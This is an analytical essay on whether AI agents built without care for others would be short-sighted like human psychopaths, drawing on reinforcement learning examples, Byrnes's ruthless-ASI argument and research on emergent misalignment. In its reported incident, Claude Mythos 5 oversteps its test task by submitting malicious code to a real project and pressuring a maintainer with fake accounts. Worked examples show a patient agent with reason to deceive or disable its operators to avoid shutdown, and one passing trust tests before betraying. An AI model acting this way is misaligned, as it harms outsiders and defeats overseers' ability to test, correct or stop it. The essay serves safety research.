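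These results fit poorly with Byrnes's expectation that people with the low-arousal kind of sociopathy care little about prestige. He could reply that enjoying compliments differs from feeling proud in private. The questionnaire asked about things like getting recognition from others, whereas Approval Reward supports long plans mainly through the approval people imagine when nobody is watching.

Consistent with this reply, Foulkes and colleagues cite a finding that people with more psychopathic traits report more helpful acts in public but fewer anonymous ones. They may respond to a real audience but not an imagined one, although anyone who simply didn't care about others would also have little reason to help anonymously.

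A direct test would give people a long, dull task and vary whether anyone will see their progress. If psychopathic people lack only the imagined kind of approval, they should keep up with others when they have an audience and fall behind when they work alone. Low arousal theory does not predict this difference, since the task is equally boring either way.

### More than one cause

Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro describe psychopathy as a change in several motivational systems at once. Reward-seeking is strong, while responses to threats, attachment to other people and impulse control are weak. The impulse-control system also weighs present urges against long-term goals and reputation, so a weak one produces short-termism whether or not a person cares about others.

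If these systems vary partly independently, someone looks like a psychopath only when several of them are extreme together. This agrees with the twin studies, which found that callousness and impulsivity share some genetic influences but not others. Only the part of their correlation that comes from shared causes would then still need explaining.

Each explanation in the table makes a prediction that the others give little reason to expect.

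| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Joint selection | Callous people leave more descendants if they are also impulsive | No direct test; findings on fertility offer little support |
| Harmful mutations or disturbed development | People with both traits have more birth complications, asymmetry and non-right-handedness | Mostly negative, but from few studies |
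| Low arousal | Callousness and impulsivity are much less correlated among equally aroused people | Good for crime and recklessness; conflicting for callousness |
| Missing Approval Reward | Psychopathic people persist normally with an audience and poorly without one | Untested; they enjoy admiration as much as others do |
| Several partly separate causes | Many people are extreme in one trait only | Supported by twin studies and moderate correlations; leaves the shared part unexplained |

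## Would an artificial agent built without care be short-sighted?

In many artificial agents, one part of the code determines what the agent values and another determines how far ahead it looks. This lets engineers come much closer to an experiment that nobody can do on people, which is to remove concern for others and see what happens to patience.

The agents considered here learn from reward. At every step, an agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a number from its reward function, the rule that determines which outcomes or thoughts are rewarding to it. Learning shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings more reward over time. Some agents also plan, using a model of the world to compare courses of action before they act. The "brain-like" designs that Byrnes studies both learn from reward and plan, as he thinks the human brain does.

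### Care and patience are separate numbers

An agent of this kind usually learns to maximize

*V* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor *γ* does the same job as the weight *w* in the repeated game. An engineer who wanted the agent to care about others could define each reward as

*r* = (the agent's own gain) + *c* × (everyone else's gain)

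Setting *c* to 0 removes all care and leaves *γ* wherever the engineer put it.

Suppose an agent with *c* = 0 can have 10 units now or 100 units in 50 steps. The later reward is worth 100 × *γ*⁵⁰ to it now.

| Discount factor | Present value of the later reward | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Take 10 now |
| 0.99 | 61 | Wait |
| 0.999 | 95 | Wait |

The agent waits if its discount factor is above about 0.955. All three agents in the table are equally indifferent to everyone else, but only one is impatient.

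Now suppose the later reward causes someone else to lose 95 units when it arrives. An agent that weighs others' losses as heavily as its own gains (*c* = 1) values the later reward at 100 − 95 = 5 units.

| Present value of the later reward | *γ* = 0.9 | *γ* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| No care (*c* = 0) | 0.5 | 95 |
| Full care (*c* = 1) | 0.03 | 4.8 |

Three of the four agents take the harmless 10 units, and only the patient, uncaring agent carries out the harmful plan. Impatience prevents the harm here because the plan's reward is delayed, but it would not prevent a theft with an immediate reward.

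OpenAI's researchers set both kinds of number in a real system. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at a video game between two teams of five heroes. A separate copy of the same neural network controlled each hero. A setting called team spirit, *τ*, determined how far the heroes on a team shared their rewards:

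a hero's reward = (1 − *τ*) × its own earnings + *τ* × the team's average earnings

If one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, the average is 2. With a team spirit of 0.3, the hero that earned the points receives 7.6 and each teammate receives 0.6. With a team spirit of 1, each hero receives 2.

The researchers set the time horizon with a different formula:

horizon = (seconds per step) / (1 − *γ*)

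Over ten months of training, the researchers raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.0 and the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds. Each step lasted 0.133 seconds, so these horizons correspond to discount factors of about 0.998 and 0.9998. When the researchers trained a second agent, they began raising team spirit on day 13 and the horizon on day 20.

Team spirit is only a rule for sharing reward among teammates. The reward function also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so each hero gained when an opponent lost reward. In the notation above, *c* was negative for five of the other nine heroes, yet the agents learned plans whose rewards came minutes later. This is good evidence that long horizons don't require goodwill, at least in a game that lasts about 45 minutes.

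Engineers can also write a time preference into the reward function. Berner and colleagues did this when they trained agents to play the video game Dota 2. Heroes become much more powerful as a game goes on, so late rewards would have far outweighed early ones. To prevent this, the team reduced every reward except the one for winning or losing by 40% for each ten minutes of play. The code that defines what an agent values can therefore also affect how much it values the future, but nothing in this adjustment refers to anybody's welfare.

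### Patience can make an uncaring agent more aggressive

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) tested how patience affects agents rewarded only for their own gains. In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. Either agent can also fire a beam at the other. A hit earns no direct reward, but two hits remove the rival from the game for a while.

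Agents with higher discount factors attacked more readily. The researchers' likely explanation is that an attack takes time and benefits the attacker only later, when it has the apples to itself. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent normally collects half an apple per step. An attacker collects nothing for 10 steps, then collects twice its normal harvest for 25 steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, it gives up 3.3 apples in present value and gains only 1.6. At 0.99, it gives up 4.8 and gains 10.

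When apples grew back very quickly, even patient agents left each other alone, because one agent couldn't collect them all. In a second game, two wolves earned more by catching their prey together, and the more patient agents were again less cooperative.

This differs from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which enough patience makes cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player because the player knows that its partner will retaliate. Leibo and colleagues' agents did not reason about how their rivals would adapt, and treated them as part of the environment. A patient agent favours whatever benefits it most in the long run, which may be keeping a bargain or getting rid of a competitor.

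### Other sources of short-termism in a machine

A high discount factor does not guarantee that an agent will plan ahead. Agents in the apple game played episodes of 1,000 steps. An agent that never earns rewards after step 1,000 has no reason to learn to prepare for later steps, whatever its discount factor. An agent trained only on tasks where grabbing the nearest reward works best will probably do so in a new task too.

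A planner that searches 20 steps ahead will miss the 100 units at step 50 unless it can also estimate how promising its position at step 20 is. Learning to make such estimates also helps agents that don't plan explicitly. OpenAI Five's computers sent its experience for training in pieces that covered only 34 seconds of play, but the network also learned to estimate how much reward would follow each piece. This let it learn from consequences that came minutes later.

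Agents can also act against their own best estimates. During training, Leibo and colleagues made their agents choose at random among eight actions some of the time, so that they would discover new behaviour. The share of random choices fell from 100% to 10%. Even at 10%, an agent that needs one particular action at each of 50 steps would complete the sequence only about 1% of the time. To an observer, it would look like a person who makes sensible plans but cannot stick to them.

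Each of the four kinds of human short-termism from the first section therefore has a rough counterpart in the settings of an artificial agent.

| In a person | In an artificial agent |
|---|---|
| Steep delay discounting | A low discount factor, or short episodes |
| Weak inhibition | Frequent random actions |
| Thrill-seeking | A large bonus for novelty |
| Indifference to punishment | Small penalties in the reward function |

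OpenAI Five, for example, lost one point when its hero died. A much smaller penalty would probably have made the agent more reckless, and a larger one more timid, without changing how it treated its teammates.

### Byrnes's argument for ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, which he published in February 2026, Byrnes goes beyond the claim that a patient, uncaring agent is possible. He expects AI developers to build one by default. His argument goes roughly like this:

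1. Consider an AI that can found a company and run it for years, or invent new fields of science, without human help. Random actions would essentially never achieve this, so something must explain how the AI finds actions that work.
2. Only two explanations are plausible. Either the AI imitates skilled humans, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them.
3. Imitation brings human decency with it, but it cannot take an AI far beyond what humans already know. The most powerful systems must therefore rely on search.
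4. A search for whatever achieves a goal will use lying, theft or force if they work. A rule such as "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and a wish for people to be happy could lead the AI to drug them.
5. Evolution prevented this in most humans by giving them social instincts. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that does the same for a machine.

Byrnes assumes that the AI can pursue a project for years, and argues from there that it would be ruthless. He isn't trying to show that a lack of care leads to patience, and his argument doesn't cover an uncaring agent that gives up after ten minutes. By a ruthless agent he means one that is indifferent to other people and to norms except where they affect its own goals. Such an agent can still make mistakes in its planning.

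Byrnes had earlier argued that brain-like algorithms can run without compassion, because high-functioning sociopaths are intelligent but have little of it. He also argued that leaving compassion out is easier than putting it in, because programmers would have to work out how to add it.

One real case is enough for an existence proof, so it doesn't matter that many psychopathic people plan badly. But Byrnes thinks that high-functioning sociopaths have some social instincts, though very different ones from other people's. These sociopaths therefore show that a mind can work well with unusual social feelings, but they are weaker evidence about a mind with none. In the discussion of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, someone asked Byrnes how to model what sociopaths want on reflection if they lack Approval Reward, and he answered that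 he didn't know.

### Objections from readers

Several readers disputed the argument in the comments, and one asked why imitation and goal-directed search should be the only two ways to do impressive things. Byrnes conceded that conventional programming can also do them, but doubted that it leads to superintelligence. He added that he would expect many people to be working on any other promising approach. This is a reasonable guess about the field, but it doesn't rule out such an approach.

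The same reader thought ruthlessness would fail in the long run. He said that if he secretly exploited his friends while pretending to care about them, they would find him out, and keeping the two stories straight would take a lot of mental effort. Byrnes replied that people easily keep two stories straight when they discuss the plot of a television show and then its actors, and that lying wears most people out emotionally because they are not sociopaths.

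The objection is strongest when others can see what an agent is thinking. Another reader imagined a world in which most agents recognise ruthless ones and refuse to deal with them, so the ruthless agents do some damage but never gain much power. Byrnes answered that unless others can read its mind, a smart ruthless AI would cooperate wherever cooperation benefited it. The reader expected that AIs could infer a great deal about one another's decisions from their behaviour. Uncaring agents would need foresight to succeed whether or not that is right, but if it is, the most successful might be those that had bound themselves to keep their promises.

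A further comment is that a patient agent can plan badly because it compares outcomes inside its own model of the world, which is always partly wrong. The longer and harder it searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that looks excellent only because of an error in the model. A 200-step plan that depends on such an error may look foolish in practice, even though the agent weighed every consequence it could foresee. Developers would have to solve this problem to make any long-range planner useful, whether or not it cared about people.

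### What each explanation of the human pairing implies

If joint selection explains why callousness and impulsivity go together in people, they do so because of the payoffs in our ancestors' environment. Training an AI involves different payoffs, so the theory gives no general reason to expect the same pairing in an AI. But agents might well learn to exploit their partners and ignore the future if a developer trained them on very short episodes, with a new partner each time and a high risk that the episode would end at any moment, because this would recreate the conditions that the theory describes.

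Low arousal has no obvious equivalent in a machine, since an agent with *c* = 0 doesn't have an underactive stress response. Designs that closely copy the brain are a possible exception. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes suggests that people want someone's approval in proportion to the physiological arousal they feel when they think of that person. If engineers copied this mechanism and then turned the arousal down, they might both weaken the agent's social feeling and make it restless. If they instead left the social rewards out of the code, arousal would not change.

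The disorder explanation gives even less reason to expect an uncaring agent to be short-sighted. A mutation that disturbs brain growth may damage both concern for others and self-control, but building an agent without concern for others would not in itself damage its self-control. Faulty training could still damage several abilities at once, but the developers would probably notice because the agent would fail at its tasks.

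If several partly separate causes link callousness and short-termism in humans, the same reasoning applies to each cause. A developer who removed one ingredient would have no particular reason to expect the others to disappear.

Missing social motives are the exception. Byrnes argues that approval keeps people working towards distant goals by making the next dull step rewarding now. If a machine's long plans depended on social rewards in the same way, removing those rewards would make it abandon them early.

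OpenAI Five shows why this could happen and how developers can avoid it. Its main goal was to win, which might be 40 minutes away, so its programmers added small immediate rewards for collecting gold, gaining experience and damaging enemy towers. These rewards served the same purpose as approval does for Byrnes's chemistry student. In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues removed them and rewarded only winning or losing, with a horizon of one hour. The agent learned much more slowly and seemed to play worse early in each game, but it still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. Immediate rewards therefore help an agent learn long plans, but they don't have to be social, and an agent with a long enough horizon can make some progress without them.

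Whether an uncaring machine would be short-sighted also depends on how well it plans. Byrnes's ideal planner would look after its reputation even without social motives, but a mediocre planner might neglect its reputation, as a callous man may. A lack of social motives could therefore make some artificial agents unreliable, especially those that have human-like drives, discount the future steeply and plan only moderately well.

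### Does the inference need the evolutionary theory?

An engineered agent built without care need not be short-sighted, because care and patience are separate settings in the agents described above. The original argument for this conclusion, that ancestral payoffs did not shape the agent, is too narrow. Care and patience would still be separate if the evolutionary theory were entirely wrong and psychopathy were a disorder, an effect of low arousal or an accident.

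Even if the theory is entirely right, it doesn't show that an uncaring artificial agent would be far-sighted. The agent could lack every cause of human impulsivity and still be short-sighted because of a low discount factor, short episodes or a poor model of the world, just as a non-smoker can still have a cough from a cold. If the theory is right, though, the link between callousness and short-termism in humans is only weak evidence about artificial agents. How developers trained an agent is better evidence of how far ahead it looks.

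### Would an agent without social rewards just seek easy ones?

The reader who pointed to sociopaths' laziness and impulsivity worried that agents without social rewards like approval might be more prone to wireheading, which means obtaining the reward signal directly instead of doing the work that is supposed to earn it. A person on heroin does something similar. Social rewards might protect against this, since most people would be ashamed to live that way.

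Byrnes replied that he saw little connection, and gave a trip to a restaurant as an example of a long plan that needs no approval. He also thinks that what triggers a reward is a separate question from whether the resulting desire is about the future.

His reply shows that non-social rewards can support long plans, but it does not show that agents will resist an easy reward when they find one. An agent that could set its own reward to the maximum might well neglect its assigned work, and its developers would call it lazy, but it would not necessarily be short-sighted.

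Suppose an agent has found a way to give itself 10 units of reward at every step, but each step carries a 1% chance that its operators will notice and shut it down for good. The table shows how much this supply of reward is worth to the agent at the start.

| Discount factor | With the risk of shutdown | Without the risk | Value of removing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92 | 100 | 8 |
| 0.999 | 910 | 10,000 | 9,090 |

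The impatient agent would give up less than one step's reward to be safe from its operators. The patient agent would give up more than 900 steps' reward, so it has a strong reason to deceive or disable them. An agent that prefers easy reward will be idle only if it isn't concerned about losing access to that reward.

### Developers' incentives

Whether uncaring agents will be far-sighted depends largely on what developers want to build. A developer who cares only about performance would tend to lengthen an agent's horizon, because longer horizons can work better. When Berner and colleagues resumed training a skilled agent with longer horizons, it won more often, up to the longest horizons they tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains diminished.

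Commercial demand also favors agents that plan ahead. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes writes of a "quadrillion-dollar market" for AIs that can work out new things on their own, as humans do. Nobody would pay much for an artificial company director that empties the company's bank account in its first week. Customers have no reason to accept impulsive software, whereas impulsiveness could persist in humans under natural selection as long as impulsive people left enough descendants.

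One reader found this encouraging, arguing that customers would refuse to buy unsafe agents and that a useful agent would need to question its own goals and check its plans for unwanted side effects. Market pressure probably would remove visible recklessness. It is much less likely to remove indifference, because customers can see whether an agent finishes the job but not whether it would mind hurting someone.

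Developers could also choose to build agents with short horizons. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that nobody needs to build AI systems whose long-term goals would have to remain safe under extreme optimization. Developers might instead give an agent narrow tasks and no stake in what happens afterwards. In the example of the 95-unit loss, a low discount factor was enough to stop an uncaring agent from carrying out the harmful plan. But agents made safe this way perform worse on long tasks, which gives competitors an incentive to build agents with longer horizons.

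### Why recklessness would be a poor warning sign

People often recognise a psychopath by a history of debts, lost jobs and convictions. A patient, uncaring agent need not have such a history, because it behaves well for as long as doing so serves its goals.

In the repeated game, a selfish agent with a discount factor of 0.9 refuses any betrayal worth less than 21 points. At 0.99 the threshold is 201 points, and at 0.999 it is 2,001. Suppose a tester offers each of these agents a series of temptations worth up to 1,000 points. The two less patient agents will give in, and the tester will learn that they are untrustworthy. The most patient agent will pass every test, exactly as a loyal one would, and then betray its partner for 2,500 points.

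Even the standard clinical checklist would miss an agent like this, because callousness and deceit alone cannot bring anyone up to its cut-off.

Caution is no better a sign of good intentions. A reader of Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argued that developers should train AIs to dislike risk, drawing on a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes objected that it might collect the payment by giving people advice that sounded good and didn't work. He also writes in the notes that he had mistakenly come to associate niceness with training that leaves some of an agent's gut reactions fixed as it learns. He now thinks that such training by itself produces phobias and risk aversion.

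Social motives may not remove the problem either. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he often pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. He worries that a superintelligent AI with similar motives could think of lies that nobody would ever discover, so nothing would hold it back. But he also points out that people act on pride, and try to live up to the standards of Jesus or even a cartoon character, who will never catch them. He went back and forth on the question for a long time. If an agent had no social motives at all, only the consequences of getting caught would restrain it.

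Reckless behaviour would still be worth investigating, since it might expose an impatient, uncaring agent early. But testers can learn little from a long record of reliable work if the agent has always had something to gain from being reliable. They would learn more from situations in which the agent would gain from betrayal and believes that nobody will find out. Byrnes doubts that such tests will work on a very capable AI, because it will probably be able to tell a test from a real situation.

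## Could a language model learn the human pairing from its training data?

When an agent learns everything from a reward function, engineers can set its care for others and its patience separately. But developers of chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT first train a language model to predict the next word in a large amount of human writing, and only later reward it for useful work. If callous people in that writing also tend to be reckless, the model could learn to pair the two traits, even though it has no evolutionary ancestors or stress response. Byrnes expects models to acquire human decency by imitating people, but they could acquire human failings the same way.

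Suppose 10% of the characters in the training text are callous, and 60% of these are reckless, compared with 20% of the other characters. Without any information about a character, a model should assign a 24% chance that he is reckless. If he then shows he is callous by shrugging off a friend's injury, the model should raise that to 60%. Similarly, evidence that a character is reckless should raise the chance that he is callous from 10% to 25%.

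A language model learns how often callousness and short-termism go together in writing, which may differ from how often they go together in people. Crime reporters mostly write about criminals who got caught, so careful ones may be underrepresented. But human writing also describes patient villains, such as Machiavellians. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) includes an emphasis on long-term personal gain in its definition of Machiavellianism. A model that became callous could therefore turn out either reckless or patient.

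### When one bad habit spreads

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning models (training them further on a small set of examples) on computer code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models, especially GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then gave toxic answers to general questions. Neither secure code nor flawed code presented as teaching material had this effect. One explanation is that the models learned what sort of character writes such code. Someone who gives a customer unsafe code without disclosing the flaws probably has few scruples, while a scrupulous teacher might write the same code to demonstrate a mistake.

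The effect also occurs outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, using 6,000 questions for each. Every set made the model broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Training on reckless advice is the most relevant case. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes financial examples that recommend putting emergency savings into volatile assets or borrowing to speculate. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that training on risky financial advice, or on encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, has led models to recommend self-harm or express a desire to take over the world. But in that paper's own experiments, which mixed such examples or bad medical advice with an equal share of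 ordinary conversations, only one of six models became noticeably misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time.

These results show that training a model to be reckless can also make it malicious, but the training examples already contain some callousness. For example, an adviser who gambles with a customer's emergency savings is risking someone else's money. A cleaner experiment would train a model to be hasty in ways that hurt only itself and check whether it became cruel.

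Researchers also have to check that the behaviour has spread to unrelated questions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put reckless advice in the prompt instead of using it for training, then excluded every test question close to finance, physical danger, medical safety or illegality, which left 35 of the original 64. Otherwise, a model that had only learned to recommend risks could look malicious.

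### Training models on dark traits

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to give models dark personalities directly by fine-tuning them on answers to personality questionnaires. They used seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. For psychopathy, they trained the models on the most psychopathic answer to each item in a 64-item questionnaire, but left out 20 items for OpenAI's models because of the company's usage policies. For Machiavellianism, they used 36 items. They then tested the models with a different questionnaire, moral dilemmas and a game that rewarded lying.

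| | Before training | Trained on psychopathy | Trained on Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy score (1–5) | 2.16 | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| Machiavellianism score (1–5) | 2.73 | 3.96 | 4.22 |
| Harmful acts endorsed when neither moral rules nor good results justify them | 22% | 50% | 54% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

The psychopathy training taught the models both callousness and impulsivity, so it could not show whether learning to be callous also makes a model impulsive. The models learned to agree strongly with "I am an impulsive person" and to disagree strongly that they feel sorry for homeless people.

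The Machiavellian training is more informative because its statements concern distrust, manipulation and power, and none mention acting on impulse. It still raised psychopathy scores at least as much as the psychopathy training did. Psychopathy scales usually include some recklessness, so the rise could reflect the human pairing. But Lulla and colleagues report only the total score, so the whole rise might come from callousness.

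They had also given their human participants two risk-taking games, one of which measured unwillingness to wait. They left both out when they tested the models, because the games depend on feedback over many rounds.

### Self-description and conduct

A model that describes itself as impulsive may not act impulsively. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave language models personality questionnaires, then tasks that measured risk-taking, honesty, bias and how readily they gave way to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but hardly changed how often it gave way to users.

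One of Han and colleagues' self-report questionnaire results does resemble the human pairing. Models that scored higher on agreeableness also scored higher on self-control. This held even in six models that had only learned to predict text, so human writing is a likely source. The link was about 1.7 times as strong in versions trained to follow instructions, perhaps partly because developers reward both kindness and diligence.

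Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, found something similar in written answers. They added a pattern to a model's internal activity to make its answers more or less agreeable, or more or less conscientious, and then asked what it would do in everyday situations. In 10 of 13 small and medium-sized models, changing either trait tended to move the other in the same direction.

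This is the closest evidence that models have absorbed the pairing, because disagreeable people tend to be callous and unconscientious people tend to be impulsive. But each answer was at most 64 tokens (roughly 50 words), and describing a sensible plan is much easier than carrying it out. The other traits often did not change together as they do in people.

Models also differ in how well they reproduce human personality. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, prompted three models to adopt various personalities, then compared the correlations between the models' traits with the correlations between the same traits in people. The match was 0.43 for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 0.06 for Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, the match between groups of people from different countries was 0.56.

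### Money now or later

Studies of delay discounting in language models disagree about whether the models have a consistent time preference. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers offered models 1,000 dollars now or some other amount up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, the shape psychologists use to describe human discounting. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers did not respond to delays and amounts as any normal discounting curve predicts.

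Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, estimated discount rates below 0.005 per day for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. With the formula from the first section, 100 dollars due in 30 days would be worth 72 dollars today to a typical person and at least 87 dollars to the models. The models' preferences also changed with context.

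A model can also appear patient by mistake. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between 20,000 dollars in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. A small model, Qwen3-4B, still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

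All these choices resemble a questionnaire more than a task, because the model neither waits nor receives any money. A model that prefers 100 dollars next month over a smaller sum now might still abandon a long programming job halfway through.

### A test of the pairing

No published study seems to have measured callousness and impatience in the same models. Researchers could train four versions of one model and measure both traits in each. They would train the first on examples of callous behaviour that show neither patience nor impatience, the second on examples of hasty behaviour that harms nobody, the third on both and the fourth on neither.

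They would then measure both traits in all four versions. For callousness, they could use a game that rewards lying. For impatience, they could offer choices between sooner and later payments, varying the order of the options, and set a long task in which a shortcut brings a small reward now but ruins a larger one later. If the model had learned the pairing from human writing, training it on either trait alone should also increase the other. If only its choices about money changed, and not its work on the long task, the pairing would be limited to its stated preferences.

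Training would probably work better than asking a model to play a psychopath. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models are worst at playing deceitful and selfish villains and do better with arrogant or ambitious ones. A model playing a psychopath might therefore show recklessness but little callousness.

The researchers should run the test on a model that has only learned to predict text, and again after developers have trained it on long tasks. The second result matters more for the agents people use.

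### What long tasks reward

Training on long tasks rewards persistence, whatever characters the model has absorbed. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one careless step ruins it. A model that is careless on 2% of steps will finish about 13% of jobs (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), while one that is careless on 0.1% of steps will finish about 90%. If only finished jobs earn a reward, training reinforces the careful behaviour nearly seven times as often.

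Like market pressure, training on long tasks need not remove callousness. If the grader checks only whether the job is finished, a model gets more reward by deceiving someone whenever that helps it finish. The training could therefore remove recklessness learned from human writing but leave the callousness in place. It might not remove the recklessness everywhere, though, since a model could learn to persist at programming and still give rash financial advice.

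### The Claude Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had left internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

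*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), AISI's full account from October, describes a simulated replay of this case. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the attack. When asked directly, after about four additions, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. When allowed to carry on, it attacked in every observed run, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

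The investigators also built 100 new simulated scenarios and tested eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the other six in 8% or fewer. When Mythos 5 held back, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas several other models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Newer Claude models attacked much less, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested for alignment, so it is unclear how much their values had improved.

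This conduct seems to differ from the human pairing in one respect, because the model kept working through a long series of steps after setbacks. But a persistent agent can still be short-termist, in the sense that it ignores what will happen to other people, or to itself, once someone discovers what it did.

The incident also doesn't show that Mythos 5 is a psychopath. The exercise called for hacking, and the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the bad arguments they catalogued all favoured carrying on. They think the motive was probably to complete the task. They also suggest that Anthropic's training for good behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they didn't know enough about the training to confirm this.
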